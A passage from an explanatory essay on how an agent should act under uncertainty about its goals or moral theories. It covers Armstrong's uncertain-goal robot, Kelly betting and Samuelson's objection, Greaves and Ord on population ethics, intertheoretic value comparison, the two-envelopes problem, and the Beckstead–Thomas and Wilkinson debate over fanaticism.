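Goals can also conflict. In another of Armstrong's variants, one square earns 1.5 under the left goal and −0.1 under the right, and a second square earns the reverse. The robot chooses the first square, which scores worse under the right goal than doing nothing. For Armstrong, the important factor is the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of policies that can improve on one goal only by doing worse on another. A small error in the credences shifts the outcome only a little if the boundary bulges outward, but can switch it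 from one extreme to the other if the boundary is flat.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a response to Armstrong's earlier post, is more pessimistic about finding good compromises. It argues that an agent's credence in a goal sets the rate at which it trades that goal against others, but doesn't guarantee the goal any share of the resources. Suppose an agent has 50% credence that it should maximize paperclips and 50% that it should maximize staples. It might invent an object that counts as both. But if each hybrid takes more than twice the material of a paperclip or a staple, a linear agent will gamble on one goal and make only that product.

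According to the same post, an agent is certain to give a goal some consideration only if its credence in that goal is above one half. Otherwise, it might sacrifice the goal completely to satisfy all the others. That threshold assumes the goals have similar stakes. In the worked case, even a credence of 99% doesn't guarantee a goal any consideration.

The post mentions one alternative, which is to multiply the goals' values together, each raised to the power of its credence:

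$$\prod_i v_i^{\,p_i} = \exp\Big(\sum_i p_i \ln v_i\Big).$$

An agent that maximizes this product never reduces a goal to zero. The right-hand side has logarithmic outer curvature, so when each goal has its own project, the agent gives each goal a share of its effort equal to its credence in that goal.

### Learning the goal first

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Armstrong that the robot is in an unusual situation because it can't learn which goal is right. If an agent can gather information about its goal, doing so is almost always better than optimizing the most likely goal or the average. Armstrong agreed.

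Learning its goal is very valuable to the robot, because it could then earn 1 a turn instead of an expected 0.501. But a linear agent has much less reason to learn when the stakes are very unequal. In the worked case, such an agent expects 100 if it works on the improbable goal without checking, and $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100.99$ if it learns the truth first. It would therefore give up only about 1% of its resources to find out which goal is right, even though there's a 99% chance that the answer would change everything it does. An agent with logarithmic outer curvature would give up about 5%.

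*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* points out that investigation eventually has diminishing returns and may leave the agent with goals that no available evidence can tell apart. Amplifications of the same goal are one example. The agent still needs a rule for dividing its effort among these indistinguishable goals.

### Kelly betting

Gamblers and investors face the same allocation problem. In 1956, John Kelly studied a gambler who bets all her wealth on a horse race, putting a fraction $b_i$ on horse $i$. Horse $i$ wins with probability $p_i$ at odds $o_i$, and if it wins, her wealth is multiplied by $b_i o_i$. In *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (2019), Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister solved this problem for every power utility function. Their solution is the formula for outer curvature, with odds in place of stakes.

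Kelly's rule, which is to bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning and ignore the odds, is the case where gamma is 1. An agent with inner curvature is like a gambler who gets equal odds on every horse and treats $p_i s_i$, scaled to add up to 1, as the chance of winning. In the worked case, this gambler treats a 1% chance as 99%. For the logarithmic agent with outer curvature, adopting the split of the logarithmic agent with inner curvature would be as bad as losing 98.9% of its resources.

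Kelly's argument for proportional betting relies on repetition. Over many independent races with the same chances and odds, each horse wins close to its expected share, so the gambler's wealth almost certainly grows faster with proportional betting than with any other fixed split.

This argument doesn't apply to goals, because a prior over goals describes a single race. If the probable goal is the right one, it is right every year, and the agent can't count on the improbable goal being right in 1% of years. An agent therefore needs some other reason to choose logarithmic outer curvature.

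### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 article, argued that repetition does not by itself justify Kelly's rule, even for investors. Samuelson accepted that the rule is "virtually certain" to leave a long-run investor richer, but expected utility also includes the improbable cases in which it does not. Samuelson showed that, for every power utility function except the logarithm, Kelly's rule is suboptimal over any number of periods and never becomes a good approximation to the best strategy.

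Kelly's defenders accept the mathematics of Samuelson's objections. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, called the objections theoretically correct but still recommended the rule for many uses. In one simulation, a Kelly gambler started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. The gambler finished with more than $100,000 in 166 of 1,000 runs, but the worst run ended with $18. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* argues that in Samuelson's counterexamples, most of the expected utility comes from events whose probability vanishes over time. It also argues that an investor who maximizes some other utility function will almost surely end up with less utility, by that same function, than if they had followed Kelly.

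Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, worked out which improbable events matter. (Their Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.) Let $q$ be the frequencies of good and bad periods over a long horizon of $T$ periods. An investor's wealth grows to $e^{r(q)T}$, and the chance of seeing frequencies close to $q$ is about $e^{-I(q)T}$, where $I(q)$ is zero for typical frequencies and larger for less typical ones. The expected wealth of a linear investor is then a sum of terms of the form

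$$e^{(r(q) - I(q))\,T}.$$

As $T$ grows, the term with the largest exponent dominates the sum, and the investor acts as if the frequencies in that term were certain to occur. These frequencies are better than typical when gamma is between 0 and 1, and worse when gamma is above 1. They are the typical frequencies, as Kelly assumed, only when utility is logarithmic.

In one of their examples, a stock gains 10% in good periods and loses 80% in bad ones, and 5% of periods are bad. If an investor puts everything into the stock, a linear utility function gives almost all the weight to histories in which about 0.9% of periods are bad. When gamma is 2, the weight goes to histories in which 22% are bad. Over a thousand periods, a typical history multiplies the investor's wealth by about 24,000, while expected wealth grows by a factor of about 2 × 10²³. Nearly all of that expectation comes from histories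 with a combined probability of well under one in a million.

These histories play the same role as the improbable goal with high stakes, but they don't require a heavy-tailed distribution. Compounding produces them even though each period's return is bounded.

A utility function can give weight to both very good and very bad improbable histories. Eden and colleagues consider an investor whose utility from wealth $w$ is $w - 1/w$, which is nearly linear when wealth is large and falls without limit near bankruptcy. This investor puts 87% into the stock and keeps the rest in cash, even though cash loses 3% every period. Without the $1/w$ term, the investor would put everything into the stock. An observer who had seen only typical histories could not explain why the investor holds cash.

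Eden and colleagues also found that an investor with constant relative risk aversion would not give up even a tiny fraction of long-run growth for a perfect forecast of the frequencies. This is a more extreme case of the linear agent, which is reluctant to give up more than 1% to learn its goal. Both already act as if the dominant scenario were true, so information can improve only the outcomes that contribute little to their expected utility.

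## When does an improbable moral theory decide what to do?

Population size can give weight to improbable moral theories, as compounding does to improbable histories in the investment example. On some theories, every additional person adds the same amount of value, however many people already exist, while on others additional people add less and less, or nothing at all. If enough people are affected, an agent that averages over all these theories will choose what the first group recommends.

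Philosophers have studied this most closely in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, and on the average view, it is the average. Derek Parfit showed that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Later theorems showed that every theory that avoids this conclusion has other implications that are hard to accept. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) argues that an honest inquirer therefore has to be uncertain about population ethics, and works out what happens if an agent handles this uncertainty by averaging across theories.

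### How many lives does it take?

Suppose an agent has 1% credence in a linear theory on which each new life is worth 1, and 99% credence in a rival theory on which new lives are worth nothing. The agent can either create $N$ lives or do something else, which is worth 100 on the rival theory and nothing on the linear one. The credence-weighted average value is $0.01N$ for creating the lives and 99 for the alternative, so the linear theory determines the choice once $N$ is above 9,900.

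With credence $p$ in the linear theory and a rival gain of $G$, the threshold is

$$N = \frac{1-p}{p}\,G.$$

If the credence in the linear theory is one in a million, the threshold is about 100 million lives. At any positive credence, however small, the linear theory determines the decision once the number of lives is large enough.

The rival theory could also give some value to new lives, as long as that value has a ceiling. This would be inner curvature, and it is what costs the rival its influence, because its stakes stop growing while those of the linear theory continue to grow. Outer curvature, applied to both theories' values before averaging, moves the threshold a long way:

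| Utility of value $v$ on the shared scale | Lives needed for the linear theory to win |
|---|---|
| $v$ | 9,900 |
| $\sqrt{v}$ | 980,100 |
| $\ln(1+v)$ | about 10¹⁹⁸ |
| $v/(100+v)$ | It never wins |

### Three scenarios

Greaves and Ord used plain averaging, without outer curvature. Besides the total and average views, they considered variable value views, on which each extra person adds less value than the last and the total value approaches a ceiling. They also included two views on which creating people has no value in itself. Presentism counts only past and present people, and necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever the agent chooses.

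In the first scenario, the agent can add one person whose life is worth living but below average. Suppose $n$ people have an average welfare of 50 and the new person would have a welfare of 10. On the total view, adding the person is a gain of 10 for any $n$. On the average view, it is a loss of $40/(n+1)$, which shrinks toward zero as the population grows. The loss on the variable value views also shrinks to zero, and on presentism and necessitarianism, adding the person is exactly as good as not adding them. If the agent has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and gives one unit on each view equal weight, it will add the person once $n$ is above 395. Making the average view's unit a million times larger would raise this threshold about a millionfold, but the threshold would still be finite.

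An agent that is split between the total and average views is more likely to follow the average view when the population is small, and will follow the total view when the population is large enough. This reverses an intuition that motivated the variable value views, since many people think that adding below-average lives is an improvement when the population is small but not when it is large.

In the second scenario, an action slightly raises the welfare of everyone alive but could cause human extinction. On the total view, the expected loss is proportional to the number of future people. Some of the other views favor the action, but only by a bounded amount, however many future people there could be.

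In the third scenario, people on Earth can pay to settle other planets. On the total view, each settlement with lives worth living adds value, so the benefit is proportional to the number of settlements. On presentism and necessitarianism, only the fixed cost to people who exist anyway matters. The average view could favor or oppose settlement, depending on how well the settlers live, but again only by a limited amount.

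Greaves and Ord also showed that once the option that is best on the total view ranks first, it stays first however many more people are added. Because the gap grows without limit, the total view can still determine the ranking when the agent has only a small chance of affecting the outcome. A rival theory could prevent this only if the strength of its opposition to the total view grew without limit as the number of people grew. A theory that reversed the sign of total welfare would do this, but nobody defends it.

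### Critical levels

Disagreements among critical-level views are the one serious exception. On these views, a new person with welfare $w$ adds $w - \alpha$ to the value of the world, where $\alpha$ is the fixed welfare level a life must exceed to make the world better. The total view is the case where $\alpha$ is 0. All of these views are linear in the number of people, so population size alone can't settle a disagreement between them.

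An average of critical-level views is itself a critical-level view. Greaves and Ord give the example of an agent with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level $\alpha$. For each new person, these contribute

$$0.4\,w + 0.1\,(w - \alpha) = 0.5\left(w - \frac{\alpha}{5}\right),$$

so the agent acts as if it had 50% credence in a critical level of $\alpha/5$. If $\alpha$ is 10, this effective level is 2. The agent will then oppose a large settlement whose inhabitants have a welfare of 1, even though it gives the total view four times as much credence as the view that opposes the settlement.

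Greaves and Ord think future people would probably live well above any plausible effective level, so the refinement shouldn't change much in practice. But the effective level is an average, so it is sensitive to the tail of the agent's credences. If those credences follow a power law in $\alpha$ with an index of 1 or less, the effective level is infinite and the agent will oppose creating anyone.

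### Are real populations large enough?

Greaves and Ord estimated this for an agent that is unsure whether future people count. They assumed that the total view and its rival assign the same value to improving an existing person's life.

In the extinction example, they supposed that humanity will last another million years on average, with seven billion people per century, or 70 trillion future people. Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would then save 700 million lives in expectation. They assumed that this reduction would require the present generation to sacrifice 0.1% of the lifetime welfare of seven billion people, equivalent to seven million lives. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on the rival view, so the total view determines the choice if the credence in it is more than about 1% of the credence in its rival.

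The result is sensitive to these guesses. If humanity's expected future were 10,000 years instead of a million, the benefit would only equal the cost, and even someone certain of the total view would be indifferent.

The total view's gain exceeds the rival's loss by a much wider margin when the choice is whether to settle other planets. In one scenario, people settle 100,000 planets, and each settlement lasts 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. If settling them lowers everyone's quality of life by 10% for a century, the total view's gain is 100 million times the rival's loss. With only ten settlements that last a thousand years each, the gain is still about 49 times the loss.

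Greaves and Ord defend averaging in the real-world cases by comparing them to home insurance, which people sensibly buy even if the chance of a claim is well under 1%. They think that, given the state of the field, nobody should have less than about 1% credence in the total and critical-level views. But averaging has the same kind of implication however small the agent's credence in these views is. For any population with wonderful lives, the agent will prefer some larger population in which every life is only just above the effective critical level. Greaves and Ord find this harder to defend and much closer to Pascal's mugging, and they accept that it may justify modifying the averaging rule for extreme cases.

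### A graded definition of fanaticism

Szabo and colleagues formalized this sensitivity to low-credence theories as a property of decision rules. They call a group of theories dominant if the rule's ranking of the options matches the ranking from that group alone but differs from the ranking from the remaining theories alone. In their example of the firefighting robot, the duty-based view is dominant under averaging, with a credence of only 0.01.

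Dominance isn't always a problem. If two theories have equal credence and favor opposite options equally strongly, it seems reasonable for a third theory with 1% credence to break the tie. Szabo and colleagues therefore ask whether improbable theories can always be dominant. A rule is $k$-fanatical if, for any theories and options the agent starts with, there are theories with a total credence of at most $k$ that would be dominant if added. Here $k$ must be below one half, and a rule is worse if it is $k$-fanatical for smaller $k$. A rule is "Pascalian" if it is $k$-fanatical for every positive $k$.

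Averaging is Pascalian. Suppose that, under the original theories, the average values of any two options differ by at most $D$. A new theory with credence $k$ will determine the ranking if it separates every pair of options by more than

$$\frac{1-k}{k}\,D.$$

In the firefighting example, the rooms' scores differ by 1 under the utilitarian view, so they must differ by more than 99 under the duty-based view for that view to decide the choice. They differ by 9,000. Szabo and colleagues prove that the maximin rule is Pascalian too. Maximin picks the option whose worst score under any theory is highest, so it ignores credences. Rules based on medians or trimmed averages do better.

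The definition allows the added theory to have any stakes, so it describes the rule, not what a particular agent is likely to believe. A defender of averaging could object that sensible agents give almost no credence to theories with absurdly high stakes, but this doesn't work against Greaves and Ord's result, because the total view gives each life an ordinary value and its high stakes come from the number of people.

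### Average views in a large world

The average view loses to the total view partly because its stakes are limited. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, showed that this contrast weakens if there are many beings whom the agent's choice doesn't affect. Suppose this background population has $Z$ members with an average welfare of $c$. Adding $n$ people with welfare $w$ changes the overall average by

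$$\frac{n\,(w-c)}{Z+n} \approx \frac{n\,(w-c)}{Z} \quad \text{when } n \text{ is much smaller than } Z.$$

This is proportional to $n$, so the average view ranks options the same way as a critical-level view with critical level $c$. Average welfare still has a ceiling as $n$ grows, but the agent's choices cover only a short, almost straight stretch of the curve.

Tarsney and Thomas consider ten billion people with a welfare of 1. An agent can either raise everyone's welfare to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, the average view favors raising welfare, no matter how many people the agent could create. But suppose the agent could create 100 billion people, and there is a background population with an average welfare of 0. By their formula, the average view then favors creating people if the background population exceeds about 4.3 billion.

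The real background is probably far larger. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, with at least a tenth dying each year. That makes at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals over 66 million years. Weighting each mammal in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons still gives a total equivalent to about 10¹³ present-day humans.

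They then calculated how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. They assumed a 50% risk, an average welfare of 1 for the ten billion people alive today and 2 for future people, and a background average of 0. The table converts their results into the share of present welfare worth giving up to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

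| View | Background population | Worthwhile sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.0000002% |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical-level (level 0) | Any | 2% |

With a background of 10¹³, the future population is too large for the straight-line approximation to be accurate. Under the average view, the catastrophe matters much more than it would without a background, but much less than it does under the critical-level view.

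When the background population is large enough, variable value views behave like the average view, and many egalitarian views behave like linear theories that give extra weight to the worse off. One exception is a view that gives each successively better-off person a geometrically smaller weight. In a large world, it gives absolute priority to the worse off, so tiny benefits to them can outweigh enormous benefits to people who are only slightly better off.

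A supporter of the average view could reply that only beings we can still affect should count. Tarsney and Thomas answer that people who hold this restricted view at different times can work against each other, even if they have the same information. The restriction also leaves a large background population, since most choices will barely change the number or welfare of wild animals over the next century.

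So curved and linear theories may disagree less in practice than they seem to. But Tarsney and Thomas compare value differences within the average view, not its stakes relative to other theories. With a background population of 10¹⁷, adding a billion people changes average welfare by about one hundred-millionth of the gap between $w$ and $c$. If a unit of average welfare has a fixed value on the shared scale, the average view will have almost no influence on the choice. This matters little when $c$ is near zero, because the average and total views then mostly agree. If the background consists of flourishing alien civilizations, the two views disagree about adding any life with positive welfare below $c$, and the choice of scale determines which view prevails.

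### Where could a shared scale come from?

Sceptics doubt that different moral theories have a common scale. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with a choice between four people at a welfare of 50 and sixteen people at 25. The total view gives these outcomes 200 and 400, and the average view gives them 50 and 25. With equal credence in both views, the larger population's expected value is higher by 87.5. Multiplying the average view's values by a million would preserve its ranking of outcomes and the ratios between its value differences, but the smaller population would then have the higher expected value. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging such numbers to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

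According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, some sceptics conclude that agents should follow their favorite theory. Others hold that what an agent ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on the agent's moral beliefs. This view gives little guidance to an agent that doesn't know which theory is true.

Content-based answers look for something that the theories value equally. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. Both of her theories give pleasure the same value for the same reasons, so she can use a unit of pleasure as the common unit. If her credence in the pleasure-only theory is $p$, an option's expected value is

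$$\text{pleasure} + (1-p) \times \text{beauty},$$

with beauty measured by how much pleasure it is worth on the theory that values both. Clara can even compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge, if she has some credence in a third theory that values both.

Tarsney presents this as a partial solution. Suppose Clara accepts the pleasure-only theory mainly on the assumption that morality is objective, and the other theory mainly on the assumption that morality depends on human attitudes. A unit of pleasure might then have a different value in each. It's also hard to see what a utilitarian theory and a Kantian one could share that would provide a unit.

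Even closely related theories can share more than one natural unit. In the scenario with one extra person, the calculation treated a unit of average welfare as equal to a unit of total welfare. One could instead assign the same value on both views to one unit of welfare for an existing person. For a population of $n$, this multiplies the average view's values by $n$. In any large population, adding the new person is then a loss of about 40 on the average view and a gain of 10 on the total view, so the total view needs more than 80% of the credence to decide the choice, instead of 1%. Greaves and Ord exclude this method from their general result, which requires a scale that doesn't vary with population size.

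Structural answers ignore what theories value and use only the pattern of numbers each theory assigns to the options. The best-known rule, proposed by Ted Lockhart, rescales every theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same size. With only two options, this removes differences in stakes, so the agent chooses the option with more than half the credence behind it. The rule also reverses the ranking in the opening welfare example, where each wider definition of who counts raised the stakes enormously. The project for people would score 0.95, the project for insects 0.049 and the project for simple systems 0.001, so the agent would follow the most probable definition.

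Tarsney reports two objections to this rule. The exchange rate between theories changes with the available options, so over several choices the agent may knowingly follow a course that is worse than an alternative on every theory it considers. Comparing the best and worst conceivable options instead would keep the rate fixed, but many theories have no best or worst option. Greaves and Ord found that improbable theories can still determine the choice under some structural methods, though less easily. They left open whether real populations are large enough for this to happen.

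Moral theories may also all assign values on one universal scale. *The Hard Problem* reports William MacAskill's comparison with electric charge, where the unit is arbitrary but one object can still have more charge than another. If value works this way, it makes sense to call one theory an amplification of another. But the agent still has to decide how likely each theory is to occupy each position on the scale, and a heavy tail in those credences would bring back the same difficulties.

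All of these methods assume that each theory specifies how much better one option is than another. Some theories may only rank the options, so they provide no values to average. *The Hard Problem* questions whether such theories deserve any credence. Such a theory could rank giving $4,999 to a malaria charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but the ranking wouldn't show that the bombing is much worse.

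### The two-envelopes problem

Even an agent that accepts comparisons between theories can get contradictory answers from them. Suppose the agent thinks that goal B's stakes are either ten times goal A's or one tenth of them, with equal probability. B's expected stakes are then $(10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05$ in A's units. But A's stakes are also either ten times B's or one tenth of them, so A's expected stakes are 5.05 in B's units, and each goal seems about five times as important as the other.

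| Unit | Stakes of A and B if B matters more | Stakes of A and B if A matters more | Expected stakes of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's stakes = 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 5.05 |
| B's stakes = 1 | 0.1 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 5.05 and 1 |

Changing the unit from A to B multiplies both stakes by 10 in the case where A matters more and divides both by 10 in the other case. The first case therefore counts for a hundred times as much as before, relative to the second. The probabilities and the ratios between the goals are the same in both rows, so the agent can't use them to choose between the rows.

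The two envelopes problem is named after a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another. Whichever envelope you hold, a naive calculation implies that the other is worth 25% more on average. Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* applies the puzzle to a choice between sparing one human or two elephants from pain. Suppose an elephant counts either as much as a human or a quarter as much, with equal probability. If the value of helping the human is fixed at 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25. If the value of helping the elephants is fixed at 1, helping the human is worth 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25.

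The essay argues that the puzzle has a solution when the uncertainty is about facts. If we know how much pleasure a human feels and are unsure only how much elephants feel, the human's pleasure provides a fixed unit, and the comparison favors the elephants. But when the uncertainty is about how much a given brain should matter, there are two different value functions, and no fact settles their relative scale.

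Shared content may not provide a unique unit for comparing theories either. In another of the essay's examples, Jim has a mostly painless childhood and dies of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian counts ten times as much happiness as suffering in his life, while a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, counts ten times as much suffering as happiness. If Jim's happiness is worth 10 under both theories, his life is worth 9 under the traditional theory and −90 under the negative one, and the average is −40.5. If his suffering is worth −1 under both, the values are 9 and −0.9, and the average is +4.05. Whether Jim's life was good on balance therefore depends on which shared value the agent uses as its unit.

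The contradiction gets worse as the agent becomes less certain about relative stakes. If the ratio between two goals' stakes is lognormal with a median of 1, each goal's expected stakes in the other's units are $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. Each goal therefore seems about 90 times as important as the other when $\sigma$ is 3, and about 270,000 times as important when $\sigma$ is 5.

Logarithmic outer curvature avoids the contradiction when every option has positive value under every hypothesis, for the same reason it made stakes irrelevant to the division of effort. In the example with goals A and B, the average logarithm of B's stakes relative to A's is zero whichever unit the agent uses, so the agent is indifferent between the two goals. For any other gamma, changing a hypothesis's unit multiplies its utility differences by a constant, which can reverse the ranking. Bounding the utility function doesn't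 remove this dependence on units, because the ceiling is a number on the shared scale, and the agent has to set that scale before it can tell which values are near the ceiling.

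## Is it irrational to let a tiny chance of enormous value decide?

A ceiling on utility limits how far an improbable goal can influence an agent. But it has drawbacks even for an agent that is certain of its goal and has no trouble with units. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the alternatives have drawbacks too.

### The devil's trades

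Their example starts with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only with probability 0.999. Each later offer multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
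| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 10¹'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks worth taking, but someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a sure year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

One response is to accept that the last ticket is the best. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Another is to refuse one of the trades because, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. They call this timidity. The remaining response is to deny that betterness is transitive, so each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

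Every theory is timid or fanatical, or it implies that betterness is not transitive. If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slightly lower probability. A finite number of these slight drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If betterness is also transitive, a tiny chance of the enormous final prize is better than the sure prize at the start, which is fanaticism.

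The proof doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent that does is fanatical if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. The same is true under Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which replaces each probability $p$ with a weight $r(p)$ to allow for more caution. A chance $p$ of a prize $y$ is then worth $r(p)\,u(y)$, which still grows without limit unless $u$ is bounded.

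An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the number of years stops after about 1,000 trades. But if the devil then squares the number of years with each trade instead of multiplying it by 10, the agent accepts every further offer. An agent with utility $x/(100+x)$ takes five trades, which gives it a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. It then refuses to lower that chance by another 0.1%, however many years the devil offers.

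Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, which already has a large literature. The usual objection is that an agent with circular preferences would pay a little for each trade in a series that ends with its original ticket.

### What a ceiling costs

Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10% chance of saving only 1,000 people, because refusing a small risk may seem reasonable when the prize is already huge. Suppose an engineer can improve the rescue so that it saves ten times as many people, but in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it saves only 999. Each further improvement multiplies the main prize by 10 and saves one fewer person in the rare case. After 1,000 improvements, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves no one. An agent that won't accept a 9.9% chance instead of a 10% chance, however large the prize, must therefore reject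 one of the improvements.

With utility $x/(100+x)$ for $x$ lives saved, the agent rejects the seventh trade. It declines to save ten billion people instead of one billion because the trade would also mean saving 993 people instead of 994 in a case that is 99 times less likely.

A ceiling can also make choices depend on events the agent can't affect. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain $n$ lives with probability $p$, whatever the agent does. The agent can fund a small project that creates $n$ lives with probability $q$, or a large one that creates $N$ lives with probability $p$.

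| Total number of lives | Probability $p$ | Probability $q$ | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy alone | $n$ | 0 | 0 |
| Galaxy and small project | $n$ | $n$ | 0 |
| Galaxy and large project | $n + N$ | 0 | 0 |

Let $N$ be a trillion times $n$, and $p$ a trillion times $q$. The large project then has a far better chance of creating far more lives. But once the agent takes the galaxy into account, it must compare a chance $p + q$ of $n$ lives with a very slightly smaller chance of many more lives. An agent that follows a timid theory rejects some trades of this form, so it won't always prefer the large project.

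Bounded utility also produces strong risk aversion at ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years would bring someone very close to the upper bound of their utility, and they must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives them 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds one second of misery on tails. They may prefer the first, because the extra years add so little utility that the extra second of misery outweighs them.

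A ceiling on utility doesn't rule out all long shots either. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) describes an agent that is almost certain the world contains 10¹⁰ people but gives a 10⁻¹⁸ chance to being alone. It must choose between adding 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is big and adding one life if it is alone. If the value of 10¹⁰ lives is close enough to the ceiling, the agent prefers the tiny chance of adding one life.

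How close to the ceiling an agent must be before it chooses badly depends on how quickly the curve flattens. With utility $1 - e^{-x/100}$, adding 10⁶⁰ lives to the big world gains only $e^{-100,000,000}$, so the agent prefers the long shot, which is worth about 10⁻²⁰. With $x/(100+x)$, the big world's gain is about 10⁻⁸, and the agent makes the sensible choice. This objection therefore counts against curves that flatten quickly, whereas the objection from the devil's trades applies to every curve with a ceiling.

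Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad things can get even less plausible than a limit on how good they can get, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when many others came before it. A lower limit also makes an agent seek risk when outcomes are very bad.

### What fanaticism costs

Fanaticism conflicts with the principle that if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better prospect. To show this, Beckstead and Thomas start with any prize $x_0$. Fanaticism implies that there is a prize $x_1$ such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than $x_0$ for sure, a prize $x_2$ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than $x_1$ for sure, and so on. A gamble that gives $x_n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, for each $n \geq 1$, is at least as good as a $2^{-n}$ chance of $x_n$ alone, which is better than $x_{n-1}$ for sure. The gamble is therefore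 better than each of its possible outcomes, so the principle implies that it is better than itself, which is impossible.

Menger's construction produces similar gambles for an agent with an unbounded utility function. Beckstead and Thomas assume only fanaticism, transitivity and the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it always turns out at least as well, so their argument doesn't depend on expected utility theory.

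Under the same assumptions, a fanatical agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. For example, if a fanatical future civilization were almost certain that infinite value is impossible, it would probably still spend nearly all its resources looking for a way to produce it instead of building a utopia, even as every failure left it slightly more certain that the search was hopeless.

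The practical effect today may be smaller. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping civilization survive and flourish might be the best policy for both finite and infinite value. But our reasons for acting would be strange. For example, the main reason not to smoke might be a slightly better chance of living until someone discovers how to make life infinitely good.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

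Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*, 2020) accepts these drawbacks because he thinks the alternatives are worse. His main example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other funds research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that might sustain minds in the far future, and has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives.

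Most people would choose the malaria charity, but Wilkinson doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies weaken the case against fanaticism, but they don't show that fanaticism is correct.

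Wilkinson concedes that someone could simply refuse one of the devil's trades, so he offers further arguments. One relies on scale independence, the principle that multiplying every outcome's value by the same positive number shouldn't change how lotteries rank. Suppose that no prize with probability $\varepsilon$ is better than a sure gain of $v$. There are then two possibilities:

- Some prize with probability $\varepsilon$ is better than a smaller sure gain. Multiplying both options by a large enough number raises the sure gain above $v$, and the ranking changes. With utility $x/(100+x)$, for example, a 10% chance of 100 is better than 1 for sure, but a 10% chance of 100,000 is worse than 1,000 for sure.
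- No prize with probability $\varepsilon$ is better than any sure gain, however small. Somewhere between $\varepsilon$ and 1, there must then be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

Utility curves with constant relative risk aversion all respect scale independence, and they illustrate this dilemma. An agent is fanatical if its gamma is below 1. If its gamma is 1 or more, it treats getting nothing as infinitely bad, so it prefers a sure penny to a 99.9999% chance of a fortune.

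### Egyptology and Indology

Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit criticized average utilitarianism because it implies that whether to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson applies the objection to decisions under risk. The principle at stake, which he calls background independence, is that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome shouldn't change how lotteries rank.

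Bounded utility usually violates this principle. With utility $x/(100+x)$, an agent prefers 100 for sure to an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. If it learns that ancient Egypt contained another 1,000 units of value, it prefers the gamble, which now has an expected utility of 0.931, compared with 0.917 for the sure 100.

But unbounded curves can have the same problem. An agent with square-root utility prefers 100 for sure to a 50% chance of 300, and the same news about Egypt reverses its preference. Under expected utility, only linear and exponential curves avoid the objection completely. The objection therefore supports fanaticism based on linear value but counts against fanatical agents with square-root or logarithmic utility.

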